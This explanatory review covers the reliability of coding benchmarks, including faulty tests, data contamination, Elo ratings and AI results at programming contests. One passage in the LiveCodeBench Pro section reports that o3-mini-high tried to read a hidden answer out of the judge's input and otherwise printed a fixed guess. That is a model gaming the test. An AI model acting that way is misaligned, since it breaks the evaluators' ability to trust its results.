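Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found in *CodeContests+* that the tests in CodeContests can also reject correct programs. They had a language model write a validator for each problem, a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules in the problem statement. Only 67.1% of the tests that Li and colleagues had generated passed. For example, a problem may promise that a network contains no loops, but a random change to the input can easily add one. A correct program can behave arbitrarily on such an input.

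Wang and colleagues then checked the tests for 10,166 problems using 1.72 million human submissions that the contest sites had judged. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. Wang and colleagues blame invalid inputs and problems with several right answers, such as "find any valid order". CodeContests stores one answer to each such problem and counts all others as wrong.

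Invalid inputs are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' procedure, which kept an input only if 30 correct programs produced the same output for it. Problems with several right answers may therefore account for more of the failures. Nearly all the problems in CodeContests are for training, and Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for the few hundred problems Li and colleagues used to evaluate AlphaCode.

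CodeContests+ replaced all the tests in CodeContests. A language model uses the problem statement to predict mistakes that entrants might make, then writes a program that generates inputs to catch them, including very large ones. A validator program rejects illegal inputs and reports the reason, so that the model can correct its generator. A checker program determines whether an answer is acceptable when several are possible.

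In the comparison of CodeContests+ with the original CodeContests, a test set counts as good if it accepts at least 90% of correct submissions and rejects at least 90% of wrong ones. CodeContests+ averaged 25 tests per problem and had over 80% more problems with good test sets than the original, which used about four times as many tests.

Faulty tests also affect training. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward for each program that passes the tests, so it gets none for a correct program that a faulty test rejects. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model once on the original dataset and once on the best problems in CodeContests+. On a separate benchmark, the version trained on CodeContests+ scored 81.2% on medium problems, against 78.6% for the other, and about one point higher on easy and hard ones. The gain is small, and some of it may come from the choice of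 problems.

In *AetherCode*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 456 problems from school olympiads and university contests and generated tests in the same way. Then 67 experienced competitors wrote more tests to catch wrong solutions that the generated tests had missed. The final tests correctly classify all of the more than 30,000 human solutions the team collected.

The experts wrote their tests to make those same solutions fail, so this perfect result doesn't show how many new wrong programs would pass, and language models may make mistakes that people don't. Partly for this reason, a second team, whose members had each won at least three gold medals in university contests, reviewed all the tests.

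### Did better tests change the ranking or only the scores?

The best evidence comes from HumanEval, where Liu and colleagues scored 26 models on both the original tests and EvalPlus's larger set. Almost all of the models scored lower on the larger set.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the ranking also changed. Two open models, Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, were no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones. However, this holds for only one of the two ways they ran the models. In the first, each model writes a single program by always choosing the most likely next piece of text. In the second, it writes 200 programs per problem with some randomness, and the score is the average pass rate.

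| Model | Single program: original tests | EvalPlus | Average of 200: original tests | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |

In the second comparison, Phind ranks first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder third on both the original and the new tests. The reversals in the first comparison involve few problems. Out of 164, Phind solved 3 fewer than ChatGPT on the original tests and 6 more on the new ones. Elsewhere in the list, only models with similar scores changed places. Better tests therefore lowered the scores a good deal but changed the ranking very little. Anyone using HumanEval to choose between two clearly different models would have made the same choice with either set of tests, but GPT-4's 88% on the original tests overstated the share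 of problems it could solve.

There is no equally clean comparison for contest problems. When AetherCode came out, OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 35.5% of its problems with one attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro 32.7% and GPT-4o 4.4%. But its problems are also harder than those in most earlier benchmarks, so the low scores can't be attributed to stricter tests. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

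Liu and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of tests that would work as well as the full set. GPT-4 scored 78.0% with 16 selected tests per problem, compared with 76.2% with 764. The most useful tests were ones that had already caught wrong programs by other models. Tests chosen only to run every branch of the reference solution at least once caught few errors, and GPT-4 scored 86.0% on them.

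### How common weak tests are

Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, looked for such faults in 274 code benchmarks and have since expanded their review to 672, published between 2014 and 2025. They found no quality check of the data, such as reading the problems or running the code, in 46% of them. About 80% had no measures against contamination, and 85% had none to make their scoring reliable, such as checking how much of the code the tests run.

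Some of these figures may overstate the problem. Cao and colleagues counted a benchmark as not deduplicated if its paper didn't mention removing duplicates, and some developers may have done so without reporting it. Code coverage is a weak standard, as the GPT-4 score of 86.0% shows, so a benchmark could meet it and still accept many wrong programs.

The number of new benchmarks with manual checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025. But so many new benchmarks appeared in 2025 that the number that did not account for code coverage nearly equalled the total for the previous ten years.

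### Where these benchmarks stand now

APPS and CodeContests now serve largely as training material, and Wang and colleagues list both under that heading. But researchers still take test problems from CodeContests, sometimes with weaker tests than Li and colleagues used. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) gave two models one attempt at each of 315 Codeforces problems from CodeContests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 63.5% overall and 28.6% of the hardest third when told to write a plan and a proof first. AlphaCode had needed a million programs per problem to reach 34.2% on its own validation set. The comparison is loose because the two sets of problems differ and, as Jha and Jha acknowledge, theirs were public before Claude was trained.

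Jha and Jha ran each program on at most three public tests. Only one of the two models' 314 failures in this setting was for running too slowly, and they conclude that efficiency is not what limits the models. But public tests are usually tiny, so they would hardly ever expose a slow program. The scores could also be too low. Each answer had a limit of 2,048 tokens for the plan, the proof and the program together, and Claude's syntax errors rose from 9 to 31 when it had to write all three. Jha and Jha attribute the increase to bad formatting, but programs cut off at the limit would produce the same errors.

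## LiveCodeBench and problems newer than the model

Organisers usually publish an explanation of the solutions within hours of a programming contest's end, and entrants post their own programs. Model developers collect this material from the web and GitHub as training data, so a model may later solve a problem by recalling a solution.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) looked for signs of this in GPT models, using problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles. It estimated how often each problem appeared in public GitHub repositories, and took account of the problem's difficulty and whether it came out before or after the model's training cutoff, the date at which the training data ends. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation*, a report on the same study, found that pass rates were related to both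 how often a problem appeared on GitHub and when it was released.

LiveCodeBench, first released in 2024, tries to avoid testing models on problems they saw in training. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench*, recorded the date of each problem's contest so that anyone can score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff. If a developer doesn't publish a cutoff, they use the model's release date.

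### Problems, tests and four tasks

The version in the published paper has 612 problems from contests between May 2023 and August 2024. Nearly all come from LeetCode, a site where many people practise for job interviews, and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Only a handful come from Codeforces, whose problems Jain and colleagues found considerably harder. They took AtCoder problems only from its beginner contests and left out the hardest problems in them. Models of the time failed almost all hard problems, so these could not have shown which models were better.

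Keyword filters removed problems with several right answers, which had caused trouble in CodeContests. AtCoder publishes its hidden tests but LeetCode does not, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote programs to generate inputs for the LeetCode problems, including some deliberately awkward or large inputs. Problems have about 17 tests on average. Scores levelled off at around 20 tests, so adding more tests of the same kind would have changed the scores little, though a different kind of test might have had more effect.

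LiveCodeBench has four tasks. One of its problems is to count the elements of a list that belong to its most frequent values. In `[1, 3, 3, 4, 4]`, 3 and 4 each appear twice, so the answer is 4.

- In code generation, the model writes a program from the problem statement and sample tests.
- In self-repair, a model whose program failed receives the error message or a failing test and tries again. A program that returned 2, the number of most frequent values, would have to multiply by how often they appear.
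- In code execution, the model receives a program and an input and predicts the output, as in an earlier benchmark called CRUXEval.
- In test output prediction, the model receives the problem statement and an input, but no program, and predicts the correct output.

Scores on any two tasks had a correlation above 0.88. Tests of the same ability should agree this closely, but the models ranged from very small to very large, which would produce high correlations on most tests. The models did differ in how much they gained from self-repair, which raised GPT-4-Turbo's score on medium problems from 24% to 37% but Gemini Pro's only from 8.5% to 9.4%.

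### Whose scores fell

Several models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after their cutoff. Scores dropped on problems published after August 2023 for DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model, after October 2023 for GPT-4o and after April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The base version of the DeepSeek model, which was not trained to follow instructions, had the largest drop. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

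Each two-month period has only about 40 LeetCode problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. This error is too small to explain DeepSeek's large drop, but it leaves the exact size of the other drops uncertain. DeepSeek's developers had also noticed that models scored higher on the July and August LeetCode contests.

On AtCoder problems, all the models' scores were fairly stable. AtCoder's solutions are public too, so publication before the cutoff evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will benefit. Perhaps people copy LeetCode solutions to other sites more often, since so many use LeetCode to prepare for interviews.

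Jain and colleagues also compared models' scores on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench's easy problems, and found a correlation of only 0.72. Commercial models and base models scored about the same on both, but many open models with further training did much better on HumanEval+ than on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-trained model, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 60% of HumanEval+ and ranked above Command R+, a model roughly 100 times larger. It solved 23% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems, while Command R+ solved 57%.

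Jain and colleagues suggest that these models overfitted to HumanEval. The gap was much smaller for the base versions, so the further training probably caused it. But the comparison can't show whether that training included HumanEval's own problems or just many short exercises like them.

### Were the later problems harder?

A fall in a model's score at its cutoff could also mean that the contests became harder. Jain and colleagues had some evidence against this, because GPT-4-Turbo's score did not vary significantly over the same months. They list its cutoff as April 2023, so every problem in the benchmark was equally new to it.

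Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, made this comparison systematic. They measured how far each model's score fell between the 160 days before its cutoff and the 160 days after. They then subtracted the fall over the same periods for control models whose training data extended past the date of the last problem. The controls could have seen the problems from both periods, so their fall should reflect only a change in difficulty. If a model's score falls by 15 points and the controls' by 6, the extra fall is 9 points.

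| Model | Cutoff | Extra fall (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | excludes zero |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | excludes zero |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | −5.8 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 5.1 | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi K2 | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.5 |

The comparison rules out anything that made later problems harder for all the models alike. It can't rule out a change that affected one model more than the controls, and GPT-5's result suggests that such changes happen. GPT-5's extra fall is negative, which memorising old solutions can't cause, and it is larger in size than the positive extra falls for GPT-4o and Claude.

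The timing is the better argument for memorisation in those two models. Their cutoffs are six months apart, and each model had a significant extra fall at its own cutoff but not at the other's. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o than for Claude. When Zhang and Stadie took difficulty into account, Claude's extra fall shrank to 7.9 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

Rewording the problems gives a more direct test. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite the statements of 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4o's score was then no longer clearly lower on problems published after its training cutoff. If the later problems had needed harder algorithms, the drop should have remained, so GPT-4o had probably recognised the wording of the older ones. The result is less conclusive because the rewriting may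 also have changed how hard the statements were to follow.

In *Perish or Flourish* (2026), GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java tasks published before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. Its pass rate for Scala dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%. Its pass rates for OCaml and Haskell, which have much less public code, were low for both periods and did not fall. This pattern is consistent with memorisation, although low scores also have less room to fall.

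A fall in scores on newer problems is stronger evidence than the absence of a fall. Zhang and colleagues took 40 scientific papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, made two kinds of question from each, and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases for fill-in-the-blank questions that used its own sentences, but in only 17.5% for questions that a language model had composed from it. A model can therefore have trained on a source without this being apparent from its answers to reworded questions. In *InteractBench* (2026), six recent models showed no sharp fall on problems sorted by year, but a split by whole years could easily hide one.

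### Old ideas and uncertain dates

A new problem can have the same solution as an old one. For example, the same program can find the fewest coins that pay a sum and the fewest planks that exactly fill a shelf. Contest organisers try to prevent close copies, and the problem setters interviewed for *FAIR* (2025) described screening proposals for novelty and near-duplicates. But some similarity is hard to avoid. *MathArena* (2025) used an AI search tool to look for earlier versions of problems from two new mathematics competitions and found several possible matches.

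In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI chose contests held after the cutoff of its o3 model and used embeddings to search the training data for similar problems. This search should find a reworded copy, but it may miss an older problem that has the same solution in a different setting, such as one about coins instead of planks.

It is legitimate to reuse familiar ideas. Human entrants practise on old problems to learn techniques they can use again, and recognising that a known technique fits a problem with a new story requires some understanding of the problem. But the skill may not extend far. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on items with the same content as benchmark questions but different wording. Scores also rose on other questions from the same benchmark,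 but not on related benchmarks. Practice on years of LeetCode problems could similarly raise a model's score on next month's LeetCode problems without making it much better at other programming.

The cutoff dates are also uncertain. Jain and colleagues give GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023 in one place and November in another. More seriously, developers often continue training a model on newer data. Kadam reports that the main training data of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025, but its later training data extends to May 2026. Anyone who used the first date would treat eight months of problems as new when the model may have trained on them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the developers of Qwen give no cutoff in the documents Kadam examined.

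### Scores near 90%

Scores have since risen so far that the benchmark no longer separates the best models. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) is a results page from an independent tester. It lists 43.4% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 90.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, which led on 1 September 2026. The top 20 models are within four points of one another. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

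The latest version of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems and ends in April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), which still uses it. Kadam gives June 2026 as the cutoff of Anthropic's current models, more than a year after the last problem. Testing models on problems newer than their cutoffs still works in principle, but someone has to keep adding problems, and even an up-to-date collection would have only a few months' worth for models with such recent cutoffs.

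Models with earlier cutoffs give better evidence of what the high scores mean. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has a stated cutoff of June 2024 and scored 83.2% on Vals AI's test. About 440 of the 1,055 problems came out after August 2024. If Vals AI counted all 1,055 equally, the model must have solved at least 60% of those, even if it solved every earlier one. GPT-5 Mini, with a cutoff of May 2024, scored 86.6%, and Zhang and Stadie found no sign of an extra fall at that date. OpenAI released both models after April 2025, so later training could have included some of the problems. But unless that training included a great many of them, these models can write correct programs for problems whose solutions they have not seen.

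*Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) similarly argued that problems newer than the cutoff may not be enough to test generalisation. It tested models on unfamiliar programs, some generated from a small custom language and others made by altering existing programs. Recent reasoning models still did surprisingly well.

Jain and colleagues chose mostly easy contests for LiveCodeBench, so a model can score 90% without having mastered competitive programming. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a separate benchmark, uses harder contests. Every LiveCodeBench problem is self-contained and precisely stated, so the score is also weak evidence of how well a model would work on large software projects.

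### What old problems are still good for

Jha and Jha tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Codeforces problems older than both models' cutoffs. A correct answer could therefore come from memory or reasoning, so they describe their scores as measuring retrieval and reasoning combined.

A wrong answer is easier to interpret than a right one, because earlier exposure to a problem should usually help a model solve it. Claude's score of 28.6% on the hardest third of the problems is therefore unlikely to understate how it would do on new problems of the same kind under the same conditions. But Jha and Jha acknowledge that the length limit sometimes cut Claude off, so they go too far when they attribute the failures to a fundamental inability to combine learned concepts.

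Old problems also work well for comparing two ways of using the same model, because its exposure to the problems is the same in both. When Jha and Jha told GPT-4o and Claude to write a plan and a proof before the program, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 46.0% to 36.8%, while Claude's hardly changed (62.2% to 63.5%). Contamination can't easily explain GPT-4o's fall. Programs cut off by the length limit can't either, since only 6 of its 199 failures with the plan and proof were syntax errors and 183 were wrong answers. Jha and Jha suggest that GPT-4o often started from a faulty argument and then wrote a program that followed it.

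Comparisons between easy and hard problems are less reliable. As with APPS, the easy problems are probably easier to memorise, so memorisation could explain part of the difference between Claude's 91.4% on the easiest third and its score on the hardest.

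## LiveCodeBench Pro, contest ratings and live competitions

LiveCodeBench's easy contests can't show how a model compares with strong human programmers. Contest sites compare people who entered different contests using Elo ratings, a method from chess that AI researchers also use for language models. LiveCodeBench Pro, released in June 2025, used such ratings to argue that models were still well below the best humans. By August 2026, AI systems had outscored every human entrant in several of the world's hardest contests.

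### How the ratings work

On Codeforces, people and problems both have ratings. A person has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. In general, a person rated R solves a problem rated d with probability

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − R)/400))

so only the difference between the two ratings matters. The best model in LiveCodeBench Pro's first results had a rating of 2116. For a problem rated 3000, the exponent is (3000 − 2116)/400 = 2.21. Since 10^2.21 is about 162, the chance of solving it is 1/163, or 0.6%. The same player would solve 66% of problems rated 2000 and 10% of those rated 2500.

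Researchers infer a model's rating from its contest results. In *CODEELO*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a bot to submit models' programs to Codeforces, which judged them with its hidden tests on the same machines as human entries. This also let them grade the problems with more than one right answer, about 30% of the total, because Codeforces has a checking program for each of them. The benchmark, usually written CodeElo, covered 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024, and each model had up to eight attempts per problem.

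Quan and colleagues place the model in each contest's final ranking and find the rating at which that place would be expected. For any given rating, the Elo formula gives each entrant's chance of finishing ahead of the model, and these chances add up to the expected number of people ahead of it. If 1,000 people enter, all rated 1500, and the model finishes 100th, each entrant should have a one in ten chance of beating it, which requires a rating of 1882.

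OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rating of the 33 models, 1578, which was above nearly 90% of human participants. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, reached 1261. Both write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not, reached 710. Most models had ratings in the range of the lowest quarter of human participants.

Quan and colleagues describe their method as free of false positives, which is true in the sense that a model gets the same verdict as a person would for the same program. But Codeforces also lets users submit inputs that break other people's accepted programs, and adds the successful ones to its tests, so the original tests must sometimes miss errors. The ratings also include a bonus for speed, because contests penalise slow answers and Quan and colleagues assumed that every model submits within the first minute. The LiveCodeBench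 Pro paper estimates that assumptions of this kind add 200 to 300 points to a rating.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

*LiveCodeBench Pro* has 584 problems from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students, and related contests. Its developers collected each problem during its contest, before any solutions were online. They left out LeetCode, where several models had done much worse on new problems than on old ones.

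LiveCodeBench Pro calculates ratings without using contest rankings, so models get no bonus for speed. Its method takes the published difficulty of each Codeforces problem and whether the model solved it, then finds the rating that makes this pattern of successes and failures most probable. It also assumes that very high and very low ratings are rare, so that a model that solves nothing still gets a finite rating. Because the rating accounts for difficulty, it can order topics differently from the share of problems solved. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of problems that need "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list, and only 37% of those that need a segment tree, a structure for answering questions about parts of a list quickly. But the segment-tree problems were far harder, with an average difficulty of 2629 against 1777, so the model's rating was higher on segment trees (2495)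 than on two pointers (1923).

The benchmark classes problems rated up to 2000 as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and those above 3000 as hard. Each model had one attempt per problem and could not run code. The table shows some results from June 2025.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating | Position among humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 | top 1.5% |
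| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 | top 2.3% |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 | top 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 | top 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, maximum reasoning | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 992 | top 57% |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 | top 83% |

All the percentages are multiples of 1/71, so the easy and medium tiers in this comparison probably had 71 problems each. If so, the standard error of the 53.5% is about 6 points.

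Medallists from international contests labelled each problem by the algorithms it needs and the kind of thinking it mainly requires. A knowledge-heavy problem becomes much easier for someone who knows a standard technique. One example is to find where a short string of 0s and 1s fits into a longer one with the fewest changes, which is a direct application of the fast Fourier transform. Logic-heavy problems require a long, careful derivation, for example of a formula for counting the ways to divide people into groups. In observation-heavy problems, the difficulty is noticing one fact, after which the program is short.

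One problem in the observation-heavy group is a game in which two players take turns removing numbers from a list. No player may remove a number smaller than the last one removed, and whoever can't move loses. The solver has to notice that the first player can win exactly when some number appears an odd number of times. With `[1, 1, 2]`, for example, the first player takes the 2 and the second has no move. Codeforces rates this problem at only 900, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro got it wrong. By the Elo formula, a person with Gemini's rating of 1992 would fail such a problem about once in 500 tries.

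The developers chose this example to illustrate the category, but the ratings by topic showed a similar pattern. o4-mini-high performed above the level of grandmaster, one of the top Codeforces titles, on segment trees, combinatorics and dynamic programming (solving a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones). Most models had ratings below 1500 on game theory and other topics that depend on an unexpected insight. All of them had trouble with problems that require handling many separate cases, often because they missed an unusual one. People's ratings varied less across topics.

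Interactive problems, in which the submitted program exchanges messages with the judges' program, were another weak point. On one, the related model o3-mini-high wrote a program that tried to read the hidden answer from the input, where it would appear only in a special testing mode. If the program found nothing there, it printed a fixed guess.

The medallists also compared, line by line, 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer errors in implementing it. Only the human programs had mistakes in reading input or printing output. The model's programs failed the sample tests in the problem statement 45 more times than the human programs.

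### Good coding or good reasoning?

The developers concluded that high scores came largely from "implementation precision and tool augmentation, not superior reasoning". Their results support only part of this.

The models' zero scores on hard problems add little to what their ratings already show. A person rated 2116 has at most a 0.6% chance of solving each of these problems and about a two-in-three chance of solving none of the 71, or higher if most were rated well above 3000. The rating is based partly on these same failures, but a failure that the formula predicts with 99% probability barely changes it. The models were clearly below the best humans in 2025, but scoring zero on the hard tier is normal at that rating and doesn't show a separate inability to reason.

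The formula may not fit models as well as it fits people, though. If the medium problems were spread evenly between 2000 and 3000, a person rated 2116 would solve about 19% of them, but o4-mini-high solved 53.5%. Most of the problems may have been rated close to 2000, or a model's success may fall less steeply than a person's as problems get harder. Under the even spread, a person would need a rating of about 2540 to solve 53.5%, and would still solve only about 7% of problems rated 3000 and 1% of those rated 3300.

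The comparison of failed programs shows that o3-mini reached its rating in a different way from people, with cleaner code and worse ideas. But because the comparison uses 125 failures from each side, more errors of one kind tend to mean fewer of the others, so it can't show how well the model reasons overall. It is also biased, because people can run the samples before they submit and o3-mini could not. A person with a wrong idea will often see it fail on a sample and drop it, so it never becomes a failed submission. This may explain some of o3-mini's 34 extra logic errors.

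Other results in the same paper count against the conclusion. o4-mini-high did best on combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees, and the medallists labelled the first two logic-heavy. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, was rated nearly 1,400 points higher on combinatorics than DeepSeek V3, its counterpart without such reasoning. Neater code could hardly explain so large a gain. On game theory, however, reasoning helped DeepSeek's model very little and Claude 3.7 Sonnet not at all.

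OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal to run its programs. Without a terminal, o4-mini at medium effort rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. LiveCodeBench Pro's developers conjectured that tools explained most of the remaining gap of nearly 400 points, but they did not test the effect of tools. They may be right, but the two ratings also came from different evaluations, and later work showed that this can make a large difference.

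### How far a rating can move

The developers of DeepSeek R1 first reported a rating of 2029 for the model, but a later report gave the same version 1530. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such differences in *When Elo Lies*. They collected 37 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025, had language models write most of the 13,691 tests, and ranked five models among the human contestants. Each experiment used eight of the contests, two from each of the site's four divisions, of which Division 1 is the hardest.

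One cause is the order of submissions, because Codeforces deducts points for each failed attempt before a success. If a model writes three programs and only one is correct, it loses no points by submitting that one first but incurs two penalties by submitting it last. Zheng and colleagues compared the best and worst orders for the same set of programs. The largest difference was 394 points, for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B in a single contest. The average effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

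The choice of contest had a larger effect. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was rated 2389 in Division 1 and 1501 in Division 4. Division 4 contests are the easiest, and one possible reason for the low ratings there is that many people solve nearly everything, so a few penalties or one missed problem drop a model many places. Zheng and colleagues used the worst submission order here, which would make this effect larger.

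LiveCodeBench Pro had found the opposite, with ratings across ten models averaging 1422 in Division 4 and 1174 in Division 1. It tested different models and ignored rankings and penalties, so both results could be correct. But they show that a model's rating depends on the method as well as the contests, and that simply subtracting points cannot correct for an easy set of contests.

Zheng and colleagues also ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating fell 349 points, from 1832 in the first run to 1483 in the third. DeepSeek v3.1's average varied by 215 points and Kimi K2's by only 29. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1348 points.

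They conclude that direct comparisons of Elo ratings are unreliable unless the settings are the same. This is a fair warning about ratings from different reports, and it weakens the case that tools explained o4-mini's missing 400 points. But the most dramatic figures come from one or two contests, and averaging over more contests reduces the noise. With 54 contests, as in CodeElo, differences between runs should be about 40% as large as with eight. Chance can't explain a gap as large as CodeElo's between o1-mini (1578) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (710), both tested on the same contests under the same rules.

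### Against the best human programmers

In a live contest, people and AI systems face the same new problems at the same time, so their results can be compared without estimating a rating. AlphaCode placed slightly below the middle in ordinary Codeforces contests from 2021, while AI systems in 2025 and 2026 entered world finals.

At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, which no human team did. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system received the same PDF of problems and the same five hours as the students. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model needed nine submissions for the last one. OpenAI said it had not trained the models specifically for this contest.

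In July 2026, OpenAI entered both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, which it also sponsored. In the heuristic division, entrants compete for the best score on one open-ended problem. OpenAI had come second in 2025, after ten hours of work, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. In 2026 the contest lasted two days, and the organisers picked a problem meant to favour people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won by a wide margin, and that Psyho guessed people would need at least a few more days to match its score. Entrants had to wait five minutes between submissions. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the final ranking used inputs that were not used for the provisional one, so tuning a program to the earlier inputs would have helped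 little.

The algorithm division had five problems with exact answers and lasted seven hours. OpenAI's system solved all five for 8,300 points, and the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. No human solved problem C or problem E. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, each incorrect attempt carries a five-minute penalty, but penalties only break ties in points.

This contest is relevant to the criticism that models win by coding well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) cites Psyho as saying that the problems in AtCoder's on-site finals require a lot of thought and relatively little code. Problems D and E were unusually hard even for this event. The system failed on both several times in the first two hours, then solved D after about three hours and E later. Psyho observed that AI was no longer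 limited to either finding a solution quickly or being helpless.

Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small amount of software that let it use more computing power during the contest. The system had no internet access. Minaiev also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. The Decoder gives no figure for the computing power used at either the ICPC or AtCoder. The amount need not always be enormous, since Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, spent $1,300 on computing when its agent finished ahead of 804 people in an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest.

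### NVIDIA at the 2026 olympiad

NVIDIA published much more detail about its system for the IOI in August 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 out of 600, above the 361.12 needed for a gold medal. The best of nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system worked during the contest itself, in two five-hour sessions of three problems each. Like the contestants, it could run code but not use the internet, and could make up to 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute. It was not an official contestant, and the IOI did not supervise the run.

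IOI problems consist of subtasks, such as a version with small inputs, and each subtask earns points separately. NVIDIA's system used this in five rounds:

1. The model wrote 200 programs for a problem.
2. Software chose ten that differed from one another and submitted them.
3. The judge returned the points for each subtask.
4. The model received the best scores so far and three of the earlier programs, and wrote the next 200.

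In the fifth round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, as well as generators for test inputs. The system ran all the programs on 100 of the generated inputs to choose the last ten submissions. In total, the model could write up to 1,800 programs per problem. The system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at once, or at most 7,600 chip-hours over the two sessions. By comparison, o4-mini-high's single attempts in LiveCodeBench Pro cost about 10 cents per problem.

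Luck played a part in the result, but probably a small one. In five later runs with a simpler final round, the system scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with a mean of 521.7, so at least one run would have finished just behind Xu.

On the 2025 IOI problems, the general version of NVIDIA's large model scored 304 points with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds. The contest result therefore reflects the model together with the sampling, selection and feedback. Ficek and colleagues call it a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

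The table shows the models' scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, the share of ICPC problems they solved and the share of IOI points they earned. Each model wrote one program per problem, and the figures are averages over repeated runs.

| Model | LiveCodeBench Pro | ICPC 2025 | IOI 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 83.8% | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.2% | 69.6% | 56.8% |
| NVIDIA's large model after contest training | 74.5% | 57.4% | 50.7% |
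| NVIDIA's small model after contest training | 71.6% | 51.0% | 48.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.4% | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| NVIDIA's small model before contest training | 17.6% | 16.9% | 21.7% |

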